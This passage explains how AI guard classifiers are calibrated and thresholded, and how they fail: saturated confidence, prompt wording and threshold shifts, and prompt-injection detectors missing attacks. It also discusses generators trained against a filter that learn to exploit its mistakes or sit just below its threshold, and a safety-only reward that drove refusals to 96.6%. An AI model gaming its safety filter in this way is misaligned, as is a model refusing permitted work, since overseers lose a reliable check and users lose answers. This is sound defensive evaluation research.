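The models that Liu and colleagues tested are now old, but the confidence of newer ones is still unreliable. *Safety Reconstructed* reports average calibration errors from 8.8% to 25.8% for thirteen guard models. Qwen3Guard 8B, released in 2025, was the best on average at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but its calibration error was 13.8%.

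LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, has the lowest calibration error. It hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the text is safe and then assuming it is unsafe. Its score depends on the difference. The paper argues that training a model to predict a single verdict word, as conventional guard models do, teaches it to react to suspicious fragments. To test this, the researchers revealed prompts to each guard model a tenth at a time. The conventional models often jumped from a low score to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, while LLaDA-Guard's score rose more gradually. This fits the argument, but the paper's direct comparison of the two scoring methods on the same trained model covers only ranking and F1, not calibration. LLaDA-Guard's calibration error is still 16.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

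Some newer guard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can make saturation worse. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined one such model for images and text and found that 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. The written reasoning has usually determined the answer before the model produces the verdict word. Such saturation leaves almost no room to adjust the threshold, and recall falls sharply under a strict false-positive limit. Na's own guard model, ResponseGuard, gives a score without written reasoning and had a calibration error of 4.3%. The comparison includes only one reasoning model, which has a different base model from ResponseGuard, so it does not prove that reasoning is always the cause.

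*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose language models instructed to flag harmful content. On datasets with no documented overlap with their training data, the guard models had an average calibration error of 13%, against 20.5% for the general-purpose models. These were mostly small models from 2024, so the gap may not hold for current ones. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard model to estimate, from a response's opening words, the risk that the response will turn harmful. The paper measures calibration against risk estimates derived from the output of language models, so its results are not comparable with those based on human labels.

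### Why a score band misses confident errors

Overconfidence can move most outputs out of the region around the threshold without changing any verdict. In the earlier example, 300 of 10,000 outputs score between 0.4 and 0.6, and they account for 135 of the classifier's 350 errors. Suppose retraining multiplies the difference between the two logits by five for every output. Scores move away from 0.5 but stay on the same side of it, so all verdicts stay the same. Only about 60 outputs now score between 0.4 and 0.6, and they include about 30 of the 350 errors. An evaluator who keeps the same band would find 9% of the errors instead of 39%, and might conclude that the new version has far fewer difficult cases.

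The expected calibration error would barely reflect the change, rising from almost zero to about 2.7%, because the classifier is right about most outputs and high confidence is nearly justified for them. The 180 harmful outputs that used to score 0.02 now have scores indistinguishable from zero.

Tests also suggest that a guard model's confident score can change when the text is reworded. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give the example of a guard model that rated the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." 98% likely to be safe, but rated "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations.", a refusal with the same meaning, only 41%. They then used a language model to rephrase chatbot responses, and recorded how often at least one rephrasing reversed a guard model's verdict. For the 8B version of Llama Guard 3, the verdict was reversed for 83% of responses with a score between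 0.25 and 0.75, as one would expect near the threshold. It was also reversed for 50% of the responses the model had confidently called unsafe, but for only 0.25% of those it had confidently called safe. The 8B version of Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, reversed its verdict on 60% of the confidently unsafe responses and only 24% of those in the middle range.

Some of these reversals may be correct. The same small language model wrote the rephrasings and checked that they kept the original meaning, so a rephrasing that softened a hateful remark could have passed the check. The confidently unsafe groups may also be small. Even so, an evaluator who looked only at middle scores would miss many unstable verdicts. Pinneri and Louizos trained the guard models to give all rephrasings of a response similar scores, which reduced calibration error by up to 40% and needed no new human labels.

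### Choosing borderline texts by rank

One remedy is to define the band by rank. The evaluator takes a fixed number of texts just above the threshold and a fixed number just below it, instead of all texts that score between 0.4 and 0.6. In the example, the 300 outputs closest to the threshold are the same before and after the logits change, and they still contain 135 errors. The evaluator should rank by the difference between the logits, because software may round very confident scores to exactly 0 or 1 and lose their order.

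Hu and Na both report results for a very wide band of this kind. They remove the half of the texts on which a model is least confident and measure errors on the other half, so agreement on the removed half can be calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Overall agreement | Most confident half | Least confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (Hu) | 86.4% | 95.6% | 77.2% |
| ResponseGuard (Na) | 82.8% | 94.5% | 71.1% |
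| Gemma-2-9B (Hu) | 82.7% | 91.6% | 73.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B (Hu) | 67.8% | 75.3% | 60.3% |

Agreement is 15 to 23 points lower in the less confident half, so the order of the scores is useful even when their values are unreliable. Agreement would probably be lower still in a narrower band around the threshold. But OLMo-2-7B is wrong about a quarter of the texts in its more confident half, and sending the other half to human reviewers would not catch those errors.

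A band defined by rank contains the same number of texts however good the classifier is, so its size doesn't measure how many cases are difficult. The band also contains different texts for each version of the classifier. If near-threshold agreement rises from 60% to 65% after retraining, the new version may be better, or its band may contain easier texts. An evaluator can separate these explanations by labelling the texts in both bands and testing both versions on all of them.

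### Choosing borderline texts by human judgement

The alternative is to let people decide which texts are borderline, for example by selecting texts on which labellers disagree. The set then stays the same for every classifier and release. This costs more, because each text needs several labels, and the selected texts may not be the ones that are hard for the classifier. Ferrao and colleagues' relabelling showed that many prompts that are hard for classifiers are clear to people.

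BELLS, a benchmark from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, uses a related approach. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) collected 990 direct prompts for *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, split equally among benign, borderline and harmful. GPT-4 proposed the labels, and two AI safety experts reviewed them and had to agree on every borderline or harmful prompt. One borderline prompt asks where to get a free copy of Adobe Photoshop, and another asks how the chatbot feels about abortion. The "borderline" label therefore means that both reviewers considered the prompt borderline, not that one said "safe" and the other "harmful".

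Borderline prompts have no right answer, so BELLS reports only the share that a system flags, called borderline sensitivity, and leaves it out of the overall score. Mariaccia and colleagues say a well-calibrated system should flag few benign prompts, a moderate share of borderline ones and most harmful ones. They found that general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet separated benign from harmful prompts well, while several specialised products did so poorly.

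"Calibrated" here has a looser meaning than a match between scores and frequencies. The general-purpose models answered only 0 or 1, so the test did not measure their confidence. A system that flags half of the borderline prompts could be applying a consistent policy or deciding at random. An evaluator could find out which by rewording each prompt slightly and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

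Some of the prompts labelled harmful also look like disputes over policy. All six general-purpose models flagged every harmful prompt about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they flagged between 3% and 30% of those in the "expert advice" category. GPT-4 flagged 30%, although it had helped to label the prompts. The short instruction to call each prompt harmful or benign probably did not convey the policy behind the labels. Human-defined categories keep the texts fixed, but the classifier and the reviewers still need to apply the same rules.

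Mariaccia and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025, and newer models have since replaced those they used. A successor study, *BELLS-O* (2026), covers 33 systems from 17 developers. It repeats the content-moderation tests five times and gives a 95% interval for each rate, which helps show whether a small difference between two systems is real.

### What rescaling can and cannot change

If the scores are overconfident, an operator can rescale them without retraining the model. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a number T before computing the score:

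s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z(unsafe) − z(safe)) / T))

The operator chooses the value of T that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled texts. A value above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.18.

Temperature scaling changes no verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, but it can change many at any other threshold. If an operator flags everything that scores at least 0.1, a text that scored 0.01 before scaling would now count as harmful. To keep the old verdicts, the operator would have to apply the same formula to the threshold, which moves it from 0.1 to 0.32. An operator who wants the threshold to reflect how bad each kind of error is should keep it at 0.1 and accept the new verdicts, provided that the rescaled scores are calibrated.

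In Hu's tests, the best values of T for the six general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Rescaling cut their calibration error to between about a sixth and a third of its original size. It also changed which texts fell in a given score band. With T = 9, texts that originally scored anywhere from 0.025 to 0.975 end up between 0.4 and 0.6.

Liu and colleagues had much less success. They fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts designed to test for excessive refusals, and applied it to all the other datasets. The average error on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3% for Llama Guard and did not change for Llama Guard 3. MD-Judge was less overconfident to begin with, and its error on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The choice of texts for fitting T explains part of the difference from Hu's results. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, the T fitted on XSTest lowered Llama Guard 3's error only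 from 20.5% to 20.4%, while a T fitted on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data lowered it to 16.4%. A temperature fitted on one kind of text may therefore do little to reduce error on another.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. It gives the guard model a blank input, divides each verdict word's probability for a text by its probability for the blank, and rescales the results to add up to one. A blank therefore scores 0.5, and at a threshold of 0.5 the method flags every text that originally scored higher than the blank. This is equivalent to lowering WildGuard's threshold from 0.5 to about 0.005 and Llama Guard 3's to about 0.1.

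This explains the uneven results. Contextual calibration cut Llama Guard 2's error from 30.3% to 14.8% on a dataset of harmful prompts, but raised it from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where only 31% of prompts are harmful. Averaged over the prompt datasets, it lowered the error of five of the six models by 0.2 to 2.9 points and raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it raised most models' error. Liu and colleagues recommend it for prompts when no labelled data is available, but the gains partly reflect how many of their benchmark prompts are harmful. An operator whose users mostly send harmless prompts could get many more false alarms.

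Both methods keep the texts' scores in the same order. If a harmful text scores below a harmless one, it still will after rescaling, and no threshold can flag the harmful text without also flagging the harmless one. Correcting the order requires a different model or more information about the text. A model with relatively good calibration can still miss many harmful texts. Even before rescaling, OLMo-2-7B's calibration error of 12.7% was among the lowest of Hu's six general-purpose models, but it missed 54% of the harmful texts, and temperature scaling changed none of those verdicts.

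## Classifiers held to a strict false-positive limit

An operator who does not trust a guard model's scores as probabilities can instead choose the threshold by the error rates it produces. The usual method is to set a maximum false-positive rate, often 1% or less, and measure recall at that limit.

### Why operators set the limit so low

Most of the texts a deployed classifier reads are harmless, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot writes one million harmless outputs and 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier that flags 10% of the harmless outputs would raise 100,000 false alarms, or 100 for every harmful output. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue that deployed classifiers often have to keep the rate below 1%, because false alarms block legitimate requests and drive users away. For the same outputs, the table uses the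 average recall of one of their classifiers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that they fine-tuned for safety.

| False-positive limit | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 198 | 16.5% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 400 | 3.8% |
| 3% | 30,000 | 548 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 626 | 1.2% |

At the 1% limit, overall agreement is 98.9%, slightly lower than the 99.9% for a classifier that never flags anything. Near the threshold, agreement depends almost entirely on which side of it an output falls on. Loosening the limit from 0.1% to 1% adds 9,202 flags, of which only 202 (about 2%) are correct. Loosening it to 3% would flag another 148 harmful outputs and 20,000 harmless ones, so the classifier correctly passes 99% of the outputs just below the threshold for the 1% limit.

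Given these counts, the 1% limit is the right choice under Elkan's rule only if missing a harmful output is roughly 45 to 135 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. An operator who thinks the ratio is lower should set a limit below 1%.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Na's finding of saturated scores came from a single guard model that reasons before its verdict. Chegini and colleagues studied the effect of reasoning on eleven open models. Each model gives its verdict at once in the "Think Off" setting and writes its reasoning first in the "Think On" setting. For models that reason by default, the researchers turned reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning section. In both settings, they computed the score from the probabilities of the two verdict words.

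The models classified prompts or responses as safe or unsafe on nine datasets. For hallucination detection, they used six datasets and judged whether a reference text supported each answer. Each cell in the table gives the result with reasoning, then without it. Accuracy is measured at a threshold of 0.5, and recall at a false-positive rate of at most 1%.

| Model | Safety accuracy (%) | Safety recall (%) | Hallucination accuracy (%) | Hallucination recall (%) |
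|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned for safety | 80.6 / 76.9 | 13.8 / 40.0 | – | – |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned for hallucination | – | – | 83.0 / 71.9 | 35.4 / 46.5 |
| Lynx-70B, fine-tuned for hallucination | – | – | 86.5 / 76.4 | 52.7 / 55.9 |
| Llama 3 1B | 65.8 / 54.5 | 3.6 / 21.7 | 55.4 / 58.0 | 2.1 / 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.7 / 80.0 | 29.5 / 31.8 | 73.1 / 67.2 | 20.9 / 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 / 78.6 | 21.7 / 33.5 | 79.1 / 75.7 | 28.2 / 46.1 |
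| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9 / 79.4 | 30.4 / 32.6 | 80.3 / 78.8 | 38.0 / 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 / 80.5 | 24.1 / 36.1 | 83.8 / 81.7 | 32.6 / 51.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 / 80.4 | 8.1 / 31.7 | 85.8 / 81.4 | 39.2 / 51.8 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 / 81.7 | 16.1 / 39.8 | 85.7 / 83.1 | 53.3 / 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 80.2 / 81.9 | 22.3 / 39.9 | 85.0 / 81.4 | 35.0 / 51.3 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but lowered average recall at the 1% false-positive limit in all 19. The loss in recall ranged from about one point for K2-Think on hallucinations to 26 points for the fine-tuned Llama model.

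Reasoning improved recall on some individual datasets, including four of the nine safety datasets for the ordinary Llama 3 8B. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, it raised QwQ-32B's recall from 26.6% to 70.6%. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the model's low false-positive rate on that dataset with reasoning on, which was only 2.4% at the default threshold. Reasoning also does better under looser limits. At a 5% false-positive limit, Lynx-8B had higher recall with reasoning than without (60.5% against 59.0%), although the fine-tuned safety model's recall was still 17 points lower with reasoning.

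The accuracy gains from reasoning are partly an effect of the fixed 0.5 threshold. On the safety datasets, Qwen2.5-14B with reasoning cleared 860 harmless texts that it had flagged without reasoning, and flagged 52 that it had cleared. It also missed 480 harmful texts that it had caught without reasoning, and caught 26 that it had missed. Accuracy rose mainly because the model flagged fewer texts. Its AUROC hardly changed (0.886 with reasoning and 0.885 without), so an operator could perhaps have gained much of the same accuracy by raising the threshold and leaving reasoning off.

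### Errors with near-total confidence

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to overconfidence. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama model gave moderate scores to more texts, including many that it misclassified. With reasoning, it scored most texts below 0.1 or above 0.9, including texts it misclassified.

To see how this happens, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each word or part of a word and recorded the score. One harmless prompt was a request for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools. Its score started at 9%, fell to nearly zero, and then climbed to 99% as the reasoning turned to scams and get-rich-quick schemes. On average, the scores of false positives rose in the same way. Some of that rise is guaranteed, because a text counts as a false positive only if its final score is above the threshold. Tracking the scores of all harmless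 texts, including those the model passed, would be a fairer test.

Recall falls because some harmless texts end up scoring as high as the clearest harmful ones. Extreme scores alone would not lower recall, because an operator could move the threshold to match if the order of the texts stayed the same. At the default threshold with reasoning on, the fine-tuned model flagged 15.3% of harmless texts and 76.9% of harmful ones. To meet the 1% limit, an operator would have to remove about 14 of every 15 false alarms. If the scores of correct flags and false alarms were thoroughly mixed, this would also remove about 14 of every 15 correct flags, leaving a recall of 5%. The actual recall was 13.8%, which is not much better.

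Asking the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 does not help. QwQ-32B's average recall at the 1% limit using stated confidence was 15.5% with reasoning and 10.0% without, and on several datasets it was zero. Under the same prompt, scores from the verdict words gave 16.8% with reasoning and 30.6% without. Stated confidence takes few distinct values, so many texts get the same score. If more than 1% of harmless texts share the highest value, only a threshold that flags nothing meets the limit.

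### Combining the two settings

The most successful remedy in the study is to run the model in both settings and average the two scores. For hallucination detection with QwQ-32B, averaging gave 86.0% accuracy and 58.0% recall, both better than either setting alone. The benefit was smaller for safety, where Chegini and colleagues report the average for the five ordinary language models. Recall stayed within about two points of the Think Off figure for four of them and fell by three points for Qwen2.5-32B. Averaging therefore keeps most of the recall and recovers accuracy for most of the models, but the operator has to run each model twice.

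Telling the models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Across the datasets tested, the models still did better overall without reasoning. Making Llama 3 8B list arguments for both verdicts raised its recall on one dataset from 15.9% to about 21%, compared with 44.0% without reasoning.

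All these recall figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set each dataset's 1% threshold using that dataset's own labels. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for AI agents, uses the same procedure and notes that this favours the detectors, since an operator has to choose the threshold in advance.

### A threshold carried to other data

In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested thresholds chosen in advance. They prompted seven models that read images and text to answer "U" for unsafe or "S" for safe, and took the score from the probabilities of those two letters. They set the thresholds on 8,109 training examples from UnsafeBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe images, then applied them unchanged to 2,037 test examples from UnsafeBench and 4,031 examples from HoliSafe-Bench.

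The table shows the false-positive rates when each score is averaged over 15 wordings of the prompt. The averages for the 1% and 10% limits are calculated from the study's results for individual models.

| Limit set on training data | UnsafeBench test, average | HoliSafe-Bench, average | HoliSafe-Bench, lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 5.3% | 0.1% and 14.2% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 17.4% | 2.6% and 27.0% |
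| 10% | 12.1% | 26.7% | 11.9% and 34.2% |

The false-positive rate exceeded the strictest limit by the largest factor. In the earlier example, an operator who planned for 10,000 false alarms would get 53,000. A simple model produces almost the same pattern. If the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve and all rise by 0.7 standard deviations, false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% become 5%, 17% and 28%. A strict threshold lies far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a modest shift multiplies the number of texts above it.

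Recall also rose, from 29.7% to 40.7% at the 5% limit, but the models had not become better at telling safe content from unsafe content. When Weng and colleagues reset the thresholds to give a false-positive rate of exactly 5% on each benchmark, recall was 26.8% on UnsafeBench and 21.2% on HoliSafe-Bench.

Calibration did not bring the average false-positive rate within the 5% limit. Weng and colleagues used the training labels to remap the scores to better probabilities, then set new thresholds for that limit. With one carefully chosen prompt per model, the average false-positive rate was 5.1% on the UnsafeBench test and 19.5% on HoliSafe-Bench. When scores were averaged over prompts, the rates were 6.0% and 17.4%, the same as before calibration. The remapping kept those averaged scores in the same order, and all 127,428 decisions that the researchers compared stayed the same.

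This is a severe test of transfer because the two benchmarks differ in both material and task. In one, the classifier judges an image alone, and in the other it judges an image together with a request. Shifts should be smaller for an operator whose traffic changes gradually. But the classifier was the same throughout, and updating the underlying model could cause a further shift.

### Prompt wording as part of the classifier

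A prompted model's threshold also depends on how the prompt is worded. Weng and colleagues' 15 prompts all asked for the same judgement, with the first letter of the answer in the same format, yet a typical input's score had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 across them. Most of this variation came from wording, and little came from whether the prompt allowed an explanation after the verdict. Models most often misjudged the inputs whose scores varied most. Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate on UnsafeBench was 17% for the most stable tenth of inputs and 46% for the least stable tenth.

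MiniCPM-V-4.5's false-positive rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording after transfer. Under the 5% limit, two prompts both gave false-positive rates between 5% and 6% on the UnsafeBench test. On HoliSafe-Bench, one gave a rate of 1.4% and the other 52.1%. The prompt with the 1.4% rate caught only 7.9% of unsafe inputs. An operator could not have told from the UnsafeBench rates which prompt would miss most unsafe inputs and which would flag too many safe ones.

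Averaging the scores from all 15 prompts reduces the influence of any one wording, so a prompt that mistakenly gives a harmless image a score of 0.99 counts for only a fifteenth of the result. Averaging needs no labels, and it had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark. Three prompts were typically enough to get 60% of the improvement over a single prompt. For MiniCPM-V-4.5, averaging all 15 gave a false-positive rate of 25.0% on HoliSafe-Bench, which avoids both extremes but is still five times the limit.

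When labels are available, Weng and colleagues recommend using a single chosen prompt if the traffic resembles the labelled data and the average if it may not. After calibration, the single prompt had a lower log loss than the average on UnsafeBench for all seven models, but the average did better on HoliSafe-Bench for six of the seven. In either case, they would check the threshold on the data that the classifier will screen.

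### Prompt-injection detectors at a fixed threshold

A threshold that no longer fits can also make a classifier miss attacks. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied three detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or message to redirect the AI system reading it. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts in a dataset of direct attacks, then kept it fixed on other kinds of text. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. All three missed instructions that change how a system answers but contain nothing harmful, such as an order to reply in code or in another language.

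The missed attacks had average scores between 0 and 0.01, which Biswas describes as near-certain misses. But a missed attack always scores below the threshold, so these scores don't show how close the attacks came to being caught unless the threshold is also known. If the threshold were 0.01, every miss would look near-certain, though some could be just below the threshold. The misses matter in practice because the detectors let through most of the injections that worked on two language models in Biswas's tests.

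The standard calibration error hid the failure. On one test set for indirect attacks, a detector had a calibration error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The set contained 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so even if the detector had been fully confident and wrong on every attack, this could have added only about 0.07 to the overall error.

The thresholds set for the 1% target were imprecise. Biswas set them using 399 harmless texts, only about four of which scored above each threshold, so the true false-positive rate on similar texts could easily be half or double the target. An operator needs several thousand harmless texts to set a 1% threshold with reasonable precision, and ten times as many for 0.1%.

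A classifier may have no threshold that meets both a performance target and a false-positive limit. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained three detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about security-related topics from public sources. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of these prompts. The researchers then searched all thresholds for one that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher and flagged at most 10% of the harmless prompts. None of the detectors had one, and the best average result was about 23% flagged. These prompts are deliberately difficult, so the figure does not estimate the false-positive rate in normal use.

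Even the length of a text can change what a threshold means. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that divides a document into short windows and flags the document if any window reaches the threshold. If each of N windows has a false-positive rate p, the rate for the document is

1 − (1 − p)^N

so a rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. To keep the document's rate at 1%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.0025% per window. The formula treats windows as independent, and windows that share words are not, so the real increase may be smaller. In the paper's tests, the detector's AUROC remained above 0.99 as documents grew longer, while the false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 rose.

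Operators can detect many of these overshoots without labels. When only one output in a thousand is harmful, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the classifier's overall flag rate is close to its false-positive rate. If an operator sets a 1% limit and the classifier starts flagging 5% of traffic, either the threshold no longer keeps false positives within the limit or a much larger share of the traffic is harmful. A fall in recall is much harder to notice. In the example with one million harmless outputs, a classifier that went from catching 400 harmful outputs to catching none would reduce total flags by less than 4%.

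## A language model trained against its own filter

When developers retrain the language model that writes the outputs (the generator), many more outputs can end up near the classifier's threshold, even if the classifier and threshold stay the same. Developers often use the classifier's verdicts in this training. In *Don't Walk the Line* (first released in October 2025, with a revised version accepted at ICML in 2026), Ball and Haupt argue that training this way moves outputs towards the threshold, and they propose a method, Boundary Guidance, that moves them away from it.

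### Training a generator to pass the filter

Developers usually reward the generator when the classifier lets its output pass. For example, the Qwen Team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). A response received a reward of 1 if the team's guard model classified both the written reasoning and the final answer as safe, and 0 otherwise.

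Under such a reward, a response that scores just below the threshold gets the same reward as one that scores near zero. Most developers also reward usefulness, and on sensitive topics a fuller answer is often more useful and closer to being harmful. The generator then gets the most reward for writing the fullest answer that still passes, which scores just below the threshold. A reward that rises smoothly as the score falls, such as 1 − s, weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, because at some point lowering the score further reduces the reward for usefulness by more than it increases the reward from the filter.

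Rewarding safety alone can make a model refuse too often. When Qwen3-4B answered without written reasoning, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. A second reward, which added a helpfulness score and penalised refusals, brought the refusal rate down to 5.3%. With this reward, the share of responses that WildGuard classified as safe rose from 64.7% to 98.1%.

The team measured safety with WildGuard and a much larger general-purpose model, Qwen3-235B, rather than the guard model it had used for training, because the generator might have learned to exploit that guard model's mistakes. With the second reward, the share of responses that WildGuard classified as unsafe fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, a factor of about 19. The share that Qwen3-235B classified as unsafe fell from 52.5% to 13.5%, a factor of about 4. At least 11.6% of the tuned model's responses were therefore unsafe according to Qwen3-235B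 but safe according to WildGuard. Crowding near the threshold could produce such a gap, but the gap was already 17.2 points before training, so the two judges probably also apply different policies.

Qwen3Guard's third verdict, "controversial", is a partial remedy. To label training data for it, the team trained pairs of models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples, one stricter than the other, and marked the texts on which they disagreed. The safety-only reward was zero for controversial responses. An operator who trains a generator with this reward but allows controversial responses in deployment has a buffer, because outputs that cluster near the strict threshold are still some distance from the looser one that the filter enforces.

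### What crowding does to the filter's errors

In the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scored 10,000 outputs, 700 of them at 0.95. Suppose training lowers the scores of 600 of those 700 to an average of 0.45, and the classifier remains calibrated.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 | 300 | 900 |
| Outputs flagged | 850 | 250 |
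| Harmful outputs written | 995 | 695 |
| Harmful outputs that pass | 247.5 | 517.5 |
| Overall agreement | 96.5% | 94.1% |

After training, the generator writes fewer harmful outputs and the filter blocks far fewer responses, but twice as many harmful outputs reach users. Training moved 600 outputs from flagged to passed. Of these, 570 were harmful before training and 270 are harmful after it. Those 270 may be milder than the originals, but the table does not account for severity.

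The number of flagged outputs also becomes more sensitive to changes in the classifier. The number of outputs scoring between 0.4 and 0.5 has risen from 150 to 750. If they are evenly spread, an update that raises every score by 0.02 now adds 150 flags instead of 30.

### Rewarding a clear verdict

Boundary Guidance rewards the generator for the distance between an output's score and the threshold. In its simplest version, which uses only the classifier, the reward is

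R = |s − 0.5|

The main version also uses a reward model, which scores response quality, and weights the two parts equally. The table compares the classifier-only reward with the two kinds of reward for passing the filter.

| Score s | 1 if it passes, otherwise 0 | 1 − s | Boundary Guidance | Chance that a calibrated classifier's verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 5% |
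| 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 5% |

An output that scores 0.45 earns only 0.05, and the generator can gain 0.40 by moving it to either 0.05 or 0.95. As the last two columns show, R is always 0.5 minus the chance that a calibrated classifier's verdict is wrong. A generator that maximises R therefore minimises the filter's expected number of errors.

Ball and Haupt reward a response that scores 0.95 because they treat the generator and filter as one system, in which the filter replaces a flagged response with a refusal. A blatantly harmful response is then less dangerous than a borderline one, because the filter is more likely to catch it. For a harmless question, however, a flagged response leaves the user without an answer, and R alone does not distinguish this from a safe and useful response. The reward model is meant to favour the useful one.

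The formula also assumes a threshold of 0.5. If an operator flags everything that scores at least 0.1, an output exactly at the threshold earns 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.50. Training would do little to keep outputs away from that threshold unless the operator changed the formula to measure distance from 0.1.

### Results for four generators

Ball and Haupt fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Llama Guard 2 was the filter. The test prompts included jailbreaks and ambiguous requests, and GPT-4 rated the responses after filtering. Each cell in the table gives average helpfulness, from 1 to 4, followed by average harmfulness, from 0 to 3.

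| Generator | Untuned | Classifier and reward model | Classifier only | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 / 0.27 | 2.26 / 0.17 | 1.40 / 0.01 | 2.38 / 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 / 0.19 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.75 / 0.03 | 2.76 / 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 / 0.07 | 2.66 / 0.04 | 2.67 / 0.01 | 2.65 / 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 / 0.14 | 2.71 / 0.03 | 2.80 / 0.05 | 2.79 / 0.05 |

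Both versions of Boundary Guidance reduced harmfulness for all four generators. Helpfulness changed little for the three larger ones. With the classifier-only reward, the smallest generator learned to refuse almost everything, much as Qwen3-4B did when its reward covered only safety.

The last column weakens the case for the method. Fine-tuning with the reward model alone, which does not reward distance from the threshold, reduced the 7B model's harmfulness by as much as Boundary Guidance did. It gave the smallest generator slightly better results than the combined reward on both measures. Only Gemma became clearly less harmful with the combined reward than with the reward model alone. The classifier-only reward also made the smallest generator clearly less harmful than the reward model alone did, but that generator then refused almost everything. Much of the improvement over the untuned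 generators may therefore come from fine-tuning on a good general reward. None of the ablations trains a generator simply to pass the filter more often, so they do not compare Boundary Guidance with the practice the paper criticises.

The averages also combine different effects on harmful and benign prompts. On plainly harmful prompts, the combined reward made the three larger generators less harmful but also less helpful, by 0.18 to 0.33 points. Many operators would accept this loss of helpfulness. On benign prompts, the 7B and Gemma models became slightly more helpful, and the 14B model hardly changed.

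The revised paper adds 1,970 long-context prompts, from a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to the 7B model's training data. With the classifier-only reward, helpfulness rose from 2.94 to 3.01 and harmfulness fell from 0.16 to 0.05. Doubling the classifier's weight in the combined reward made almost no difference. The training algorithm mattered more. The main experiments used GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. With PPO, an older algorithm, the 7B model's harmfulness fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, a change that was not statistically significant.

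Smaller filters gave worse results. The 7B model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with the 2-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma, and from 3.02 to 2.71 with a 125-million-parameter Granite classifier. Harmfulness fell by more than with Llama Guard 2, but these filters had let more harm through initially. Harmfulness ended at 0.11 and 0.14 respectively, compared with 0.03 for Llama Guard 2.

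### When the filter is confidently wrong

All these scores come from a language model, and the choice of judge affects the conclusion. When Ball and Haupt had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the generators trained with the classifier-only reward, harmfulness again fell for all four. But helpfulness fell by 0.24 points for the 7B model and 0.20 for Gemma, whereas GPT-4's ratings had shown small gains for both. Only the 14B model improved on both measures with both judges. The evidence that this training reduces harmfulness is therefore stronger than the evidence that it doesn't reduce helpfulness.

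A more basic concern is that the reward depends on the classifier's confidence even when its verdict is wrong. The method is justified only if the odds of harm keep rising with the score. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that this condition can fail if the classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, and that training might then produce more of that harm. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 had an average calibration error of 23.2% when classifying responses, so the concern applies to the filter used here.

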